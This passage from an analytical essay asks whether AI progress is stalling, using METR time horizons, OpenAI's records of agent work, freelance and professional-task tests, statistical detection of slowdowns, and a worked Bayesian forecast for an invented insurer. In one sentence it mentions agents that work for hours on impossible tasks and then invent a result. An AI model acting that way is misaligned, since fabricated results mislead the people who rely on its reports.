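If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 58% and 44% instead of 46% and 35%. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44, shrinking a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. If half of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would be about four and a half hours, still less than the six to nine hours that Naam's 33-fold ratio implies. Researchers would also be unlikely to keep spending thousands of dollars a day on agents if half of their requests were impossible.

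This is the best of the three objections, because even a modest share of impossible tasks has a large effect at 80% success. But it doesn't fully excuse the agents' failures. Good employees notice when a task is impossible and say so, and an agent that reports a missing password after two minutes is more useful than one that works for six hours and invents a result. Knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks would make the comparison fairer.

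### A lower level or slower growth?

Models that perform worse at work than on tests may still be improving just as quickly at work. If the time horizons on tests and at work both double every 3.6 months, an 18-fold gap means that models would reach the forecast levels at work 15 months late, and a 33-fold gap means 18 months.

The table below starts from a test horizon of 40 hours and a work horizon of 2.2 hours, both at 50% success. The later figures illustrate the difference and aren't forecasts.

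| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Work horizon, same pace | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 220 hours |
| Work horizon, half the pace | 2.2 hours | 7 hours | 22 hours |
| Work horizon, plateau | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |

Many of the known differences between tests and ordinary work would make AI perform worse at work without necessarily slowing its improvement. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of such differences for its original tasks: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a mistake severely. Lee adds that at work the goal can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Witkin concludes that METR's chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will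 replace knowledge workers. That goes too far if these differences lower performance by the same amount every year, since the chart would then still show the pace of improvement.

OpenAI's records show that progress has not plateaued on the research tasks they cover, unless success rates changed mostly because the tasks changed. The 50% horizon doubled every 3.5 to 5 months, depending on the slopes, about as fast as METR's or somewhat slower.

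The case for slower growth is stronger at 80% success. OpenAI's 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double if each month has its own slope, but this slowdown disappears if both months share one slope. The slower estimate would mean that agents are succeeding more often at long tasks while still failing many short ones, which fits the Princeton team's finding that reliability lags behind accuracy.

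Naam compares June with October and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. Faisal reports that the gap between the two roughly tripled. At METR's latest pace, test horizons would have grown only about 2.2-fold in those four months, so the gap would have widened by only that much even if OpenAI's real horizon had not grown at all. A tripling means either that the real horizon fell or that the forecast rose faster than METR's measured trend. AI 2027 assumes that the trend speeds up, so the gap between its forecast and the real horizon can widen quickly even while agents improve at a steady rate.

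The records also cover only four months at one company, while researchers were delegating more and more work. The lower level is well supported for AI research. Slower growth is plausible at high success rates, but the records so far don't establish it.

### Evidence from paid work

AI research is an unusual occupation, and its researchers build the tools they use. Two tests of work from other occupations give very different impressions, mainly because their requirements differ.

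The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, product videos, games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compared that work with the freelancer's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best of the first six agents tested, passed 2.5% of the projects. Failed attempts included damaged files, unfinished work and work that looked amateurish.

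OpenAI had published GDPval a month earlier. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include writing a legal brief and a nursing care plan. Experts in the occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

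Within a few weeks, one test suggested that AI could match professionals about half of the time and another that it could complete one freelance project in 40. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the model gets the relevant files and a precise description of what to produce. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to use design software and inspect the result by sight, which was a known weakness. The tests also score work differently. A model can win in GDPval when an expert prefers its report to a colleague's, but the expert may still want to correct the report before sending it to a client, so a win doesn't always amount to automation.

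The 2.5% figure is too old to describe what agents can do now. It is still a reason to think that test scores can overstate the level of ability in ordinary work, because the same generation of models looked close to professional standard when someone else had defined and prepared the task. The rapid rise in GDPval scores is evidence that progress isn't limited to maths and code, as are the steady gains across most occupations in the MIT study of over 6,000 text tasks. Neither GDPval nor the MIT study measures how well a model would do if it had to find out for itself what the client wanted.

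Hong's test at Epoch comes closer to that, but "none met the standard" is an all-or-nothing result from one point in time. Repeating the test with the same tasks and graded scores would give much better evidence about the rate of improvement.

### Why checkable work improves faster

The usual explanation for the gap concerns reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

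This works best when scoring is quick, cheap and accurate. If a program's tests take a minute to run, one computer can score a thousand attempts at a bug fix in about 17 hours. It might take three months to learn whether a decision about what to research was right, so one team would get four scores a year. Even then, if the project failed, it might be unclear whether the idea was bad or the team was unlucky.

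Developers can ask people or other models to judge such work immediately, but these judgments contain errors. If a judge prefers the better of two answers only 70% of the time, 30% of the comparisons train the model toward the worse answer. More comparisons can average out random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident writing, which will teach the model to write confidently whether or not it is right.

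Many people who expect AI to keep advancing accept this account. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews mostly with experts who think scaling up current methods could be enough to automate most cognitive work. It still lists weak performance on hard-to-check tasks as one of eight remaining limitations. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, which training had not focused on, but it had little earlier data for comparison.

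Some of OpenAI's records don't fit the explanation well. Code for serving models is easier to test automatically than most written communication, yet agents succeeded at 25% of the coding tasks and 69% of the communication tasks. The communication tasks may have been shorter or judged by a lower standard. Still, agents evidently don't succeed at a task just because it can be checked in principle. An agent that changes a large company's software also needs to know how the rest of the system works, and colleagues often haven't written that down.

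Another limit is that even when results are easy to check, someone still has to decide what to try next, and each attempt costs money. One example is the public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which METR used to test agents. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5% to the training time, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made none that survived careful verification. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be used in principle, but that many weren't very original. People spent most of their effort on ideas that failed.

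The size of the plateau this mechanism would cause depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. If they don't carry over at all, judgment should stay about where it was while coding scores rise. If only part of each gain carries over, work that needs judgment would keep improving but fall further behind checkable work, as in the half-pace row of the table above. Opus 5.5's better grade for designing evaluations is a small sign that skills do carry over, or that developers have found other ways to train judgment.

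OpenAI researchers who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Researchers who work on initial training, however, said they had developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one recalled that it had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

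## How long does it take to tell a plateau from a pause?

If progress in AI stopped completely, METR's time horizons would probably take six to twelve months to show it. If the pace only halved, detecting the change could take nine months to two and a half years. Detecting either change would not show whether the earlier trend was about to resume. AI progress seemed to plateau for about a year in 2023 and early 2024, but this turned out to be a pause.

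### The lull of 2023 and 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The table shows some of the models that held the record, with scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Release | Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
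|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 130.8 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |

The record rose by less than one point in the 11 months after GPT-4's release, then by almost 16 points in the next 10. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no model since has led the index for much more than three months, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

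Nobody had this series in spring 2024, because Epoch AI built the index later. But a careful observer could have concluded from separate test results that no public model was clearly better than GPT-4, which was already a year old. This should have raised her estimate of the chance of a plateau, but it was far from proof of one.

The evidence would have been weak even with the index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, so the record fell about 7 points short of the trend during the lull. But each of the two scores has a confidence interval more than 12 points wide. If their errors are independent, the shortfall is a little more than one standard error. Revisions to the index are also larger than the gain she would have been trying to measure. GPT-4 scores 122 instead of 125.8 in the version that Globaia, an educational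 site, used in November 2026.

She could also have looked at the companies behind the leader. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.2 in July 2023 to 126.6 in February 2024, and Meta's rose from 113.6 to 119.1 between July 2023 and April 2024. The record stayed flat partly because it moves only when a new model beats the best one, and OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But if there were a ceiling, several companies would also reach GPT-4's level and get no further, so their progress fitted both explanations until someone clearly passed GPT-4.

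The lull also shows up in time horizons. METR estimates a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 14 minutes by then.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Growth that starts out exponential and later runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. For a time horizon *h* with a ceiling *L*, the usual formula is:

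$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is almost identical to the exponential *L*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged. Early data therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling approached soon from a high one approached later.

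The table follows three made-up horizons that all start at about five hours and at first double every four months.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2,000 hours | Ceiling of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 12 | 40 | 39 | 32 |
| 16 | 80 | 77 | 53 |
| 20 | 160 | 148 | 80 |
| 24 | 320 | 276 | 107 |
| 28 | 640 | 485 | 128 |

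After a year, the horizon with the lowest ceiling is only a third of a doubling behind the one without a ceiling, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. It falls a full doubling behind at month 20, when it has doubled four times and can double only once more. If a forecaster fits an S-curve much earlier than that, her estimate of the ceiling will mostly reflect noise and her own assumptions.

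A technology can also advance through several S-curves in a row, as one method runs out and another takes over, possibly after a lull. The lull of 2023 and 2024 could be an example, with gains from larger initial training fading before gains from reinforcement learning arrived. Even so, a new method might not follow the next lull.

### How many models does it take to detect a slowdown?

Suppose the doubling time for time horizons lengthens from four months to eight. A new leading model appears every three months, and each is above or below the trend by about 0.7 of a doubling (a factor of 1.6). On average, the first model after the change falls short of the old trend by 0.375 of a doubling, the second by 0.75 and the third by 1.125.

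An observer who knows the old trend and the date of the change can estimate the loss of pace from these shortfalls. The number of standard errors by which it differs from zero is, on average:

$$z = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{t_1^2+t_2^2+\dots+t_n^2}$$

Here Δ is the loss of pace in doublings per month, *σ* is the scatter, and each *t* is the number of months from the change to a model's release. The pace has fallen from a quarter of a doubling per month to an eighth, so Δ is 0.125. After three models, at 3, 6 and 9 months, the square root is 11.2 and *z* is 2.0. If progress stops completely, Δ is 0.25 and *z* reaches 2.4 after only two models. It therefore takes about nine months to detect the slowdown at two standard errors, and about six to detect a complete stop.

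These are averages. The slowdown has only an even chance of having crossed the line by nine months, and about an 80% chance by one year.

The scatter of 0.7 doublings is an assumption, but it lies between two estimates from METR's data. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of seven record-setting horizons in METR's January 2026 post, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 131 days and a scatter of about 1.0 doubling. That doubling time matches METR's estimate for models since 2023. A line fitted to only the five models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 90 days and a scatter of about 0.5. The longer line fits worse mainly because the period it covers includes the lull.

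Estimates for recent models may scatter more than the second figure suggests. METR gives GPT-5 an interval of 117 to 480 minutes, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of nearly one doubling, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure that model precisely.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows the old trend exactly. In the last two columns below, the observer has to estimate it from eight models released over the previous two years.

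| Scatter, in doublings | Pace halves, old trend known | Progress stops, old trend known | Pace halves, old trend estimated | Progress stops, old trend estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 9 months | 6 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 9 months | about 30 months | 12 months |

At a scatter of 0.7, an observer who doesn't know the trend has to wait twice as long to detect a slowdown. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume she knows when the change happened. If she has to search for the date that looks most like a change, she will sometimes find an apparent break in a steady trend.

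After nine months, she may be confident that horizons have stopped growing, but she still wouldn't know whether growth would resume. The lull after GPT-4 lasted longer than that and then ended. A future stop would have to last well over a year before its length alone distinguished it from that lull. Before then, she would need evidence about its cause, such as whether companies had run out of data or were between large training runs.

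### Why estimates of the trend disagree

METR reports three doubling times for its 50% horizons, which differ only in the first year they include. The last column extends each one.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

The lull explains much of the disagreement. Horizons grew by about half a doubling in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by six doublings in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. A trend that starts in 2023 includes both periods, while one that starts in 2024 includes all of the rapid growth but little of the lull. The fastest figure describes 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but using it to forecast several years ahead means assuming there won't be another lull, which the slower figures partly allow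 for.

Progress may really have sped up in 2024, apart from any effect of the choice of starting date. Epoch AI estimates that progress on the Epoch index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. It also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the change in the same METR series to around February or March. With so few models, the estimated date can move by half a year depending on the method.

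The date of the acceleration limits its possible causes. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the LessWrong post points out that several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score in May is consistent with that objection.

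In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight possible shapes for the trend, from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date. They fitted each shape to the earlier part of a series, tested its predictions for the following months, and repeated this with more data. On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate.

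None of the eight candidate shapes levels off as an S-curve does, although those made of separate straight lines could have bent downwards. The exercise therefore gives good evidence that progress sped up after 2023 but weak evidence about whether it will continue. Abrupt changes are also easier to model than gradual ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that its method looks for a single breakpoint, though real accelerations may be more continuous.

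The index and METR's horizons agree, but they are not independent evidence of the acceleration in 2024. Lewis argues that test makers choose tests with current models in mind, so the acceleration could reflect an error that both measures share. If new tests happened to suit the skills that companies had just begun to train, both curves would steepen.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of access and about 15 staff interviews, is the most direct recent evidence against a slowdown. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, relying partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on that index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using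 AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR could include models that Anthropic hasn't released, which avoids the delays that distort public charts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment in his newsletter thezvi, says that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

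Other parts of the evidence are less secure. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, so that some of its rapid progress was catching up. In that case, 1.4 is closer to the truth for AI as a whole. METR's other explanation is that the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. The first possibility resembles 2023, when companies whose models trailed GPT-4 improved quickly while the record did not change.

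The comparison also depends on the earlier period. Infobae reports that METR warns growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that the use of AI in Anthropic's research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed doesn't translate directly into the company's. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

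Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which METR had agreed to allow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that publishing the causes could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. That is some evidence of METR's independence, but outsiders still lack the redacted data.

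Even if the measured doubling is right, the pace could then fall back, stay doubled or rise further. Suppose a model family normally gains 15 points a year on an index, and one unusually successful training run adds another 14. The index rises by 29 points that year and by 15 the next. If the doubling lasted, the index would rise by 29 points in both years. If there were a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research further, it would rise by more than 29 in the second.

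Globaia summarises estimates of what these readings would mean for 2027. If one larger training run caused most of the jump, the underlying pace might be 1.2 to 1.5 times the old one. If the doubled pace holds, 2027 will bring about as much progress as two years at the old pace. If there is a feedback loop, a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, predicts four to five years' worth. METR's finding about compute is some evidence against the first reading, but one year of data isn't enough to distinguish between the other two.

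### What happened after earlier claims of a plateau

The "scaling wall" reports of November 2024 came mostly from unnamed people inside AI companies. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the results of scaling up initial training had plateaued.

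The narrow version of that claim held up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.2 on the Epoch index, 7 points above the latest GPT-4o but below two reasoning models, o1 from December and the smaller o3-mini from January. Larger initial training still helped, but less than the new method did. The broad version, that AI as a whole had stopped improving, proved wrong within weeks, when o1 raised the record by almost 6 points.

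In August 2025, the evidence for a plateau was GPT-5. Newport asked in his essay whether AI might not get much better, and many users saw little improvement over the models they already had. GPT-5's gain on the index was also small. It scored 3.2 points more than o3, released four months earlier, and only 1.3 more than o3-pro, released in June. By comparison, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 7.2 points.

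A small step doesn't imply slow progress if steps come more often. Epoch AI's *GPT capabilities progress* compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead, and found dramatic gains on the tests that mattered at the time, like those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher on the index than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. The sceptics seemed right for a few months, as the record rose by only another 0.3 points until mid-November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154.0.

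The doubts of early 2026 were more varied. Bengio thought it possible but unlikely that progress would hit a wall. Understanding AI questioned whether the latest acceleration in METR's horizons was real or a statistical artefact. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* accepted the acceleration but predicted that it would fade in 2026 or 2027. A commenter on the post noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth after o3, although the 50% horizon had not.

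Progress on checkable tests didn't slow in 2026. METR's November update found that time horizons had kept growing, and the record on the index reached 174 that month. METR later called its highest values unreliable, so the doubt about measurement was justified. The question about the 80% horizon is still open, and OpenAI's records of real tasks don't resolve it.

| Claim | Record on the index at the time | Later record | Gain |
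|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall, November 2024 | 136.4 | 154.0 (November 2025) | 18 points in 12 months |
| GPT-5's reception, August 2025 | 150.0 | 174 (November 2026) | 24 points in 15 months |
| Doubts of early 2026 | 154.0 | 174 (November 2026) | about 20 points in 10 months |

The last two rows combine two editions of the index, so the last gain is approximate, although GPT-5 scores 150 in both.

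Three failed claims in two years are a reason to distrust a claim of a plateau based on one disappointing model. They are much weaker evidence that the next claim will be wrong, because false alarms would also come before a real plateau, and all three claims came while companies were rapidly expanding the same new training method. If that method stops producing gains, the record of 2024 to 2026 won't be a good guide.

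### The current case for a slowdown

An expert panel writes an assessment every five years for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the main conclusions of the November 2026 edition. One is that scaling, which drove the main advances of the past five years, is running into limits on data and compute. According to Constantin, the panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer.

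That predicts a change in method more than a plateau. The same list describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented and says the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), that year's AI Index, a separate annual report, concluded that capabilities were advancing quickly. Neither the list nor the AI Index supports the view that improvement has already stopped.

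Progress still faces real limits, including the supply of data. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage for tasks where a program can score a model's attempts, because the model can then generate its own training material. It helps less with work that depends on judgment, so a data shortage could widen the gap in AI performance between the two kinds of work before it slowed progress on tests.

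Money is the more obvious constraint on compute. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion, each year's run needs four times as much computing as the last, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. The cost of the largest run then nearly triples every year and reaches about $190 billion after five years. *METR Time Horizons* similarly argues that the growth in compute can't last much beyond 2030, because it would then cost trillions of dollars.

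Revenue has so far grown fast enough to postpone the problem. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growing eightfold a year for five years would multiply revenue by about 33,000, so growth has to slow down well before then. The AI100 panel, however, writes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

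Data centres also need electricity and land. The panel says they are straining energy and freshwater supplies, and Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Local opposition can delay construction even when a company has the money and the chips. Such delays would slow expansion a few years from now, but they wouldn't reduce existing capacity.

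*METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons had historically both grown three- to fourfold a year. If compute growth drives horizon growth proportionally, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would make horizons take twice as long to double. But horizons have grown much faster than their historical rate since 2024, and METR's work at Anthropic found an acceleration that faster compute growth didn't cause. Better methods can evidently make up for some missing compute, though this may not last, because developers need compute to test those methods.

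When companies began using reinforcement learning heavily, it took up a small share of their compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Suppose it starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while the total grows fourfold a year. After one year, its share is 25%. Another tenfold increase in the next six months would require more compute than the company has. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

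*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow for this reason, from doubling every three and a half months back to doubling every seven. It also mentions Toby Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more compute per task, an approach that would reach a similar limit as each task becomes more expensive. In both cases, the earlier gains would remain. After two years at the faster pace, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years at the slower one.

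By November 2026, this slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's 50% horizons, but the post's prediction runs to the end of 2027. METR's team at Anthropic saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though it said its view had changed several times and it wasn't confident. The AI100 panel looked five years ahead, so it could be right about the limits even if METR is right about the coming year.

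If the doubling time returns to seven months in January 2027, the change won't be obvious at first. With the same scatter of 0.7 and four leading models a year, the change would reach two standard errors in October 2027 if the old trend were known exactly, or in about April 2028 if the old trend had to be estimated.

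## How should a forecaster respond to apparent stagnation?

Before a flat curve changes her estimate, a forecaster can work through six steps:

1. Name the quantity she is forecasting: a test score, success on real tasks, or adoption.
2. Check that her measure of it can still move.
3. Convert the results to failure rates, log-odds or time horizons.
4. Compare the quiet period with the usual gap between advances.
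5. Look at inputs, such as computing power and spending.
6. Update, by asking how likely each observation would be with and without a plateau.

Take an invented insurance company whose staff assess claims for water damage. New assessors need two years of training, so the company asks a forecaster whether it will still need them by then. She has four observations that might point to a plateau:

- Staff complain that the newest model is no better than the last one.
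- The best score on an insurance exam has stayed at 97% for a year.
- On a harder test, where the best score is 45%, no model has set a record for nine months.
- A year ago, the best public model failed 40 of 200 past claims files. Today's best model fails 39.

### Choosing the quantity and the scale

The company wants to know whether a model can settle a claim without correction, so the forecaster should predict how often the model will fail on claims files. Exam scores are a poor substitute for that failure rate. Adoption is a separate question, because other insurers could start using a model that still fails too often for this company.

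Even "time horizon" is too vague unless the forecaster names the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check now look about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, compared with an earlier prediction of about four times. The same post estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as METR's, a far smaller gap than Naam calculates.

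Connecting a milestone to a measure can be even harder. The AI Futures Project used to predict when coding would be fully automated from METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method's weaknesses "huge" because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

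The exam fails the second step. Suppose its answer key is wrong on 2.5% of the questions. A model that scores 97% is then making mistakes on only 0.5% of all questions, and halving those mistakes would raise its score by 0.25 percentage points.

Performance can also reach a ceiling set by the world rather than by the test. AI systems now predict world events almost as well as the best people. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70–30 that they will go far beyond human forecasters, rather than soon level off because nobody can predict such events much better. If they did level off, the reason might be that elections and wars are partly random, and the insurer could learn nothing about claims from that.

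The claims result is flat whichever scale is used. The failure rate went from 20% to 19.5%, and the log-odds of success went from 1.39 to 1.42. With 39 failures left, the measure could still show a large improvement.

### Is the quiet period unusual?

Suppose the harder test has usually had a new record every three months. If records came at random at that average rate, the probability of a gap of at least nine months would be e^(−3), or 5%. But model releases come in clusters, and progress has previously resumed after a long lull, so the forecaster doubles the probability to 10%.

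The forecaster also gives a 20% chance that, if progress is continuing, companies have finished better models without releasing them. In that case, long gaps between releases would be common, and the failure rate on the claims files would often stay the same, since she can only test public models.

| | Chance of this case | No record for nine months | Failure rate on claims unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
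| Progress continues, companies hold back their best models | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Progress continues, companies release as usual | 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Progress continues, both cases together | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Plateau | | 80% | 60% |

For the percentages in the last column, "unchanged" means 36 to 44 failures. With a true failure rate of 20%, she would get a count in that range almost 60% of the time. If the rate had halved, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. The 2.5% is there because a much smaller improvement could also have left 39 failures.

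Data on the inputs to AI development can help a forecaster interpret apparent stagnation. If results are flat while companies spend less on training, progress may resume when spending recovers, but if spending has doubled, current methods may be reaching their limits. Outsiders mostly see revenue and capital spending, but METR's team at Anthropic had much better data, which according to thezvi included training compute by area, the efficiency of algorithms, and spending on AI agents over time.

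In this example, spending is still growing quickly. The forecaster already knew that when she put the chance of a plateau at 15%, so she shouldn't lower her estimate for the same reason again.

### Combining the four observations

An earlier calculation showed that a single mistake by a model hardly changes the odds of a plateau. The staff's complaints aren't much more informative, because people complain about new models whether or not the models are better. She would expect complaints 99% of the time if progress had plateaued and 90% of the time if it hadn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

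She assigns the same ratio to the exam. There is perhaps a 10% chance that she is wrong about the faulty questions, and if she is, continued progress would have raised the score visibly above 97%.

| Observation | Chance under a plateau | Chance if progress continues | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plateau afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 15% |
| Complaints | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 16% |
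| Exam score still 97% | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 18% |
| No record for nine months | 80% | 20% | 4 | 46% |
| Failure rate on claims unchanged | 60% | 10% | 6 | 84% |

The two observations people are most likely to mention in conversation change her estimate by three points, while the other two change it by 66 points.

But 84% is too high, because multiplying the ratios treats the nine-month gap and the unchanged failure rate as independent. If progress is continuing, companies holding back their best models would make both more likely. The chance of seeing both is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 (with models held back) plus 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.025 (without), or 5%. Treating them as independent gave 20% × 10%, or 2%. Under a plateau, the chance of seeing both is 80% × 60%, or 48%.

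The complaints should drop out altogether, because the staff use the same public models that she tested. That leaves the exam and the joint result:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 1.1\times\frac{0.48}{0.05}\approx 1.86$$

These odds correspond to a 65% probability of a plateau, which is still a large increase from 15%. The chance that progress is continuing is now about one in three, up from one in six in the first calculation. Her next step is to find out whether companies have unreleased models that are clearly better. If they don't, the probability of a plateau rises well above 65%.

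### Forecasting with several paths

So far she has weighed a plateau against everything else. The company also needs to know how fast models would improve without a plateau, so she can use four paths. The failure rate halves every year if the trend continues, every two years in a slowdown, and every six months under acceleration. In a plateau, it stays at 20%.

Before the four observations, the forecaster gave a 50% probability to the trend continuing, 25% to a slowdown, 15% to a plateau and 10% to acceleration. She now gives a plateau 65%. She divides the remaining 35% by judgement, giving 20% to a slowdown, 12% to the trend continuing and 3% to acceleration, because slow improvement explains the results better than fast improvement.

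| Failure rate on claims files | In 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued trend | 14% | 10% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Slowdown | 17% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Plateau | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Acceleration | 10% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Average with the old weights | 15% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Average with the new weights | 18% | 17% | 16% | 14% |

The new weights raise the six-month forecast by three percentage points and the four-year forecast by nine. The six-month forecast changes less because all four paths start from today's failure rate and take time to separate.

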